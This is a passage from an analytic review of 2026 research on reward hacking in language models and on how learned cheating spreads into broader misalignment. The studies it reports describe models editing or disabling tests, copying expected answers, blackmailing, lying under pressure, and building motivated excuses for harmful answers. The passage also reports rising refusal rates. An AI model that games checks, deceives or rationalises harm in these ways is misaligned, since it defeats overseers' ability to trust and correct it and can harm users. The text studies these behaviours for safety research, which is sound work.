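Cheating raised the average score only slightly, from 0.265 to 0.298, if we leave out the blackmail test, whose general design critics consider unrealistic. The control may also be weaker than it looks. If the patched environment kept the incorrect tests, hardly any attempt could have earned a reward, so the model would have learned very little. Models trained equally hard on problems with correct tests would make a better comparison.

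### Permission to cheat

Jose and Stastny also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions present the cheating as acceptable. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to get past the grading script. In the other, they asked it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the developers find faults in their environments. The models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

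Permitting the model to cheat is the most informative manipulation for studying the link between cheating and blackmail, because the problems, the tests and the reward stay the same. If the two were connected as rigidly as short stems and poor use of nitrogen in dwarf wheat, a few words of permission should have made no difference. The link seems to depend on how the model interprets cheating, since cheating leads to other misconduct when it goes against the developers' wishes but not when they request it.

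A simpler explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when the instructions ask for it, and the conduct tests leave those instructions out. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game in which a model can either find the right expression or rewrite the file that tests its answer. They told a model to exploit this loophole during training, then removed the instruction, and the cheating almost disappeared. Inoculation may therefore confine both the cheating and anything that would have spread from it to prompts that ask for cheating.

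Jose and Stastny's ordinary runs also used special instructions that the conduct tests left out, and misconduct still spread. But an explicit request to cheat is a much clearer cue than a description of possible tricks. A fairer test would take inoculated models that still cheat when not asked to, and check whether they behave well in other situations.

Another replication found no benefit from inoculation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models from the OLMo and GPT-OSS families. When the instructions described the tricks, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but wider misconduct did not reliably follow. Even in the runs of this kind that they single out as the most misaligned, the average rate of misconduct across their tests was only 4.0 to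 6.4 per cent.

The instruction that asked for cheating produced the highest average rate of misconduct, the opposite of what inoculation should do. In a reply to a commenter, the team agreed that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions from Golechha and colleagues' inoculation experiments. The side effect barely occurred, so inoculation could not have reduced it much. The result doesn't refute Jose and Stastny, but it doesn't give them independent support from these models either.

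### Beliefs implanted beforehand

Inoculation prompting requires control over the training prompts. Jose and Stastny tested whether implanting a belief beforehand would protect a model during later training that its developers don't control. They used synthetic document finetuning, training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that describe cheating as a valuable way for developers to find and fix faults. The model then spoke well of cheating, kept to this view when challenged, and rated examples of its own cheating more favourably.

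However, once the model with the documents learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models without them. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36 (higher is worse). The documents alone had already raised the score on the blackmail test from about 0 to about 0.9. Excluding that test, learning to cheat raised the average score of the model with documents from 0.298 to 0.432, four times the increase in the original model. In the patched environment, the score of the model with documents rose only to 0.334.

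Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that they were supposed to weaken. This is plausible, since a text written to argue that cheating isn't misaligned still mentions the two together.

A second set of about 19,000 documents claimed that AI systems which exploit loopholes also tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. Learning to cheat did not make the original Llama model give consequentialist reasons more often, and training on the documents alone had little effect. After both, the model gave such reasons much more often. Unlike fox breeders, the experimenters could choose in advance which trait would accompany the trained behavior.

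Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one. Two sets of documents are too few to establish this as a general rule. The researchers acknowledge that the beliefs also differ in other ways, such as how precise they are and how strongly pretraining had already linked the ideas.

### Where the wider misconduct did not appear

OpenAI's o3 run produced no emergent misalignment, but it also contained little successful cheating for misconduct to spread from.

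Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide a stronger test. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for cheating in programming environments, and its rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. They also asked each of their models eight questions used to detect emergent misalignment, repeating each question 25 times. After every kind of training, at most 0.5 per cent of answers were egregiously misaligned.

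They also trained two models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the tests before grading so that the models couldn't pass by editing them. Both models had previously learned to follow a written set of rules. After the bug-fixing training, the models cheated less than before on one set of impossible tasks. On another set, one model's cheating rate stayed at 0.5 per cent and the other's rose to 6.4 per cent, compared with 52 and 13 per cent after training that rewarded cheating. Ordinary coding practice evidently doesn't teach models to cheat much in code.

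It did seem to have other side effects. One model cheated more on written tasks that announce a crude scoring rule, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note. Its rate rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Both models also lied more often when put under pressure to state something false:

| Model | Lies before (%) | After ordinary coding (%) | After rewarded cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that its constitution assigns the rules | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
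| Told that the rules serve American interests | 18.2 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

Training on ordinary coding accounts for more than half of the increase in the first model. In the second, lying rose more after ordinary coding than after rewarded cheating. Without this control, someone might have attributed the whole increase to rewarded cheating. But each model had only one ordinary coding run, so chance could explain some of the increase.

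### Rewarding good conduct

Good conduct can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had written criteria for a good response, so these rewards depended on judgement rather than a checkable answer. A comparison model received only the usual training, with the same amount of computing.

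The model with the extra traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations fell significantly. In a narrower experiment, the team rewarded good conduct only in conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, for example, rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent.

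The improvements depended on the rewards. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly under the original rewards, but none did when the team used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

The model may also have improved partly by refusing more often. Its refusal rate on these evaluations rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases where neither model refused, and found that scores improved on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. But seven of the 20 measure traits they had trained. On the other thirteen, the average gain is about 6 points, with practically no gain on the tests for scheming and for deception in the chain of thought.

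Another possible explanation is that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use material from real conversations, and the model improved on 14 of them. The average gain across those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test awareness would produce this pattern, but the realistic evaluations may instead have left less room for improvement.

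### Correlations between evaluations

If rewarding honesty about health also reduces cheating in code, the two behaviors may have something in common. Before running their training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for signs of this in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. Their table of correlations is a rough counterpart of the *G* matrix, since it shows which traits tend to vary together.

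The average correlation was 0.107. When the team shuffled the scores at random, 95 per cent of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The relationship is still weak, because two scores with a correlation of 0.107 share only about 1 per cent of their variance.

The team also used *principal component analysis*, whose first component is the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variance. Thirteen models allow at most twelve components, so the average component accounts for about 8.3 per cent. The first component is always the largest, and even in shuffled data it accounted for 15.3 to 20.8 per cent. Statistically removing differences in general ability lowered the average correlation to 0.063 but left the first component's share almost unchanged, at 28.8 per cent.

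This is evidence of some common structure, but not yet of a shared mechanism. The *G* matrix describes inherited variation within one breeding population, whereas these 13 models are related products of one company, more like Felsenstein's 40 species. If OpenAI separately improved its newer models' training against deception and their training in medicine, both scores would rise together even if nothing inside the models connected them.

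The health experiment is better evidence, because the researchers changed one kind of conduct and saw others change too. But it doesn't show why the others changed. The model could have become more honest in general, more cautious, or better at recognising what evaluators want.

### The same reward with different starting models

Whether cheating emerges depends on the model. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight standard models on their arithmetic game, only two learned to cheat. They then had the other models imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 per cent of which happened to be cheats. Several of them then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating more than 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the cheats from that model's examples, its cheating stayed near zero. One Llama model didn't learn to cheat even when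 its examples included cheats.

The cheating also spread to a standard coding benchmark. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. This model had disabled the test in the arithmetic game, but on the benchmark it typically cheated by copying expected answers into the program. The models had apparently learned something more general than a single trick, though the study didn't look for misconduct outside code.

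Khursheed and colleagues found that the starting model also affects how a model justifies what it does. They had trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for harmful answers that the rules forbade, and all of them learned to give such answers. The models with a constitution preceded 92 per cent of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply. One reasoned that a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way for only 34 per cent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

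This is *motivated reasoning*, in which a model produces arguments for a conclusion it was already likely to reach. A model that consults its rules can earn the reward only by setting them aside. If an excuse helps it do so, training selects for the excuse, which is then not a by-product, even though the reward covered only the answers. The excuse would serve no purpose without the habit of consulting rules, which came from the earlier training.

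The models with a constitution raised the question of harm or permission far more often, in about 86 per cent of their seriously harmful answers against 24 per cent for the original. Among the answers that raised it, theirs were also much more likely to interpret the rule narrowly (72 against 25 per cent), so consulting rules more often explains only part of the difference. Deleting the excuses and letting the models continue would show whether the answers depend on them.

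Some of the other changes look like drift. After two runs of the same training on cheating, which had nothing to do with food, one model still chose the favoured cheeses 99.7 per cent of the time, and the other chose them only 46.4 per cent of the time. The preference for American companies weakened more consistently, even after training on ordinary coding, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that change.

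### Personas and rival explanations

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow training changes the character, or *persona*, that a model adopts. In the version Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding unauthorised cheating would then favour a character who cheats, and in human writing such characters often also lie and threaten. A character who cheats because the developers asked it to is more like a hired tester, which would explain why inoculation works.

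On this account, the persona is a shared mechanism, much like a gene with several effects, and pretraining supplied the connections. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe two experiments that support this account. Wang and colleagues found internal signals for toxic characters, and strengthening those signals increased misconduct across many tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppressed signals associated with a helpful assistant, and that reactivating them improved the model's conduct. Because these researchers changed the signals directly, their evidence is stronger than correlations between scores.

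This explanation does not easily account for the failure of the implanted documents. The model had apparently adopted a character that approved of cheating for good reasons, yet it behaved worse after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny answer that the documents changed the views the model expressed without removing the older association. That may be right, but a hidden association could be used to explain any failed prediction. A better test would be to measure, before reinforcement learning, how strongly examples of cheating activate the signals for a malicious character, and use the results to predict which models will misbehave.

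A rival explanation is that training on bad behaviour damages the model. The essay *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues against this, partly because inoculation, which tells the model that its developers permit the behaviour, can stop the spread. Inoculation should not have this effect if the cause is damage, because damage should not depend on permission.

Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that models learn to disregard their developers' wishes. This would also explain inoculation without assuming that the model adopts a character, since cheating on request respects those wishes. But a generally disobedient model should also be less willing to follow harmful instructions. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models with implanted documents scored worse than the other cheating models on all ten measures, including two on which a worse score means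 more cooperation with harmful requests.

Other models may learn only to exploit a visible test or scoring rule. This fits Khalifa's models, whose cheating spread to other programs, and gpt-oss-20b, which learned to cheat while egregious misconduct stayed near zero. It does not fit the Llama model that resorted to blackmail, because that situation had no score to exploit. The same reward for cheating may therefore strengthen a general character in one model and a narrower habit in another.
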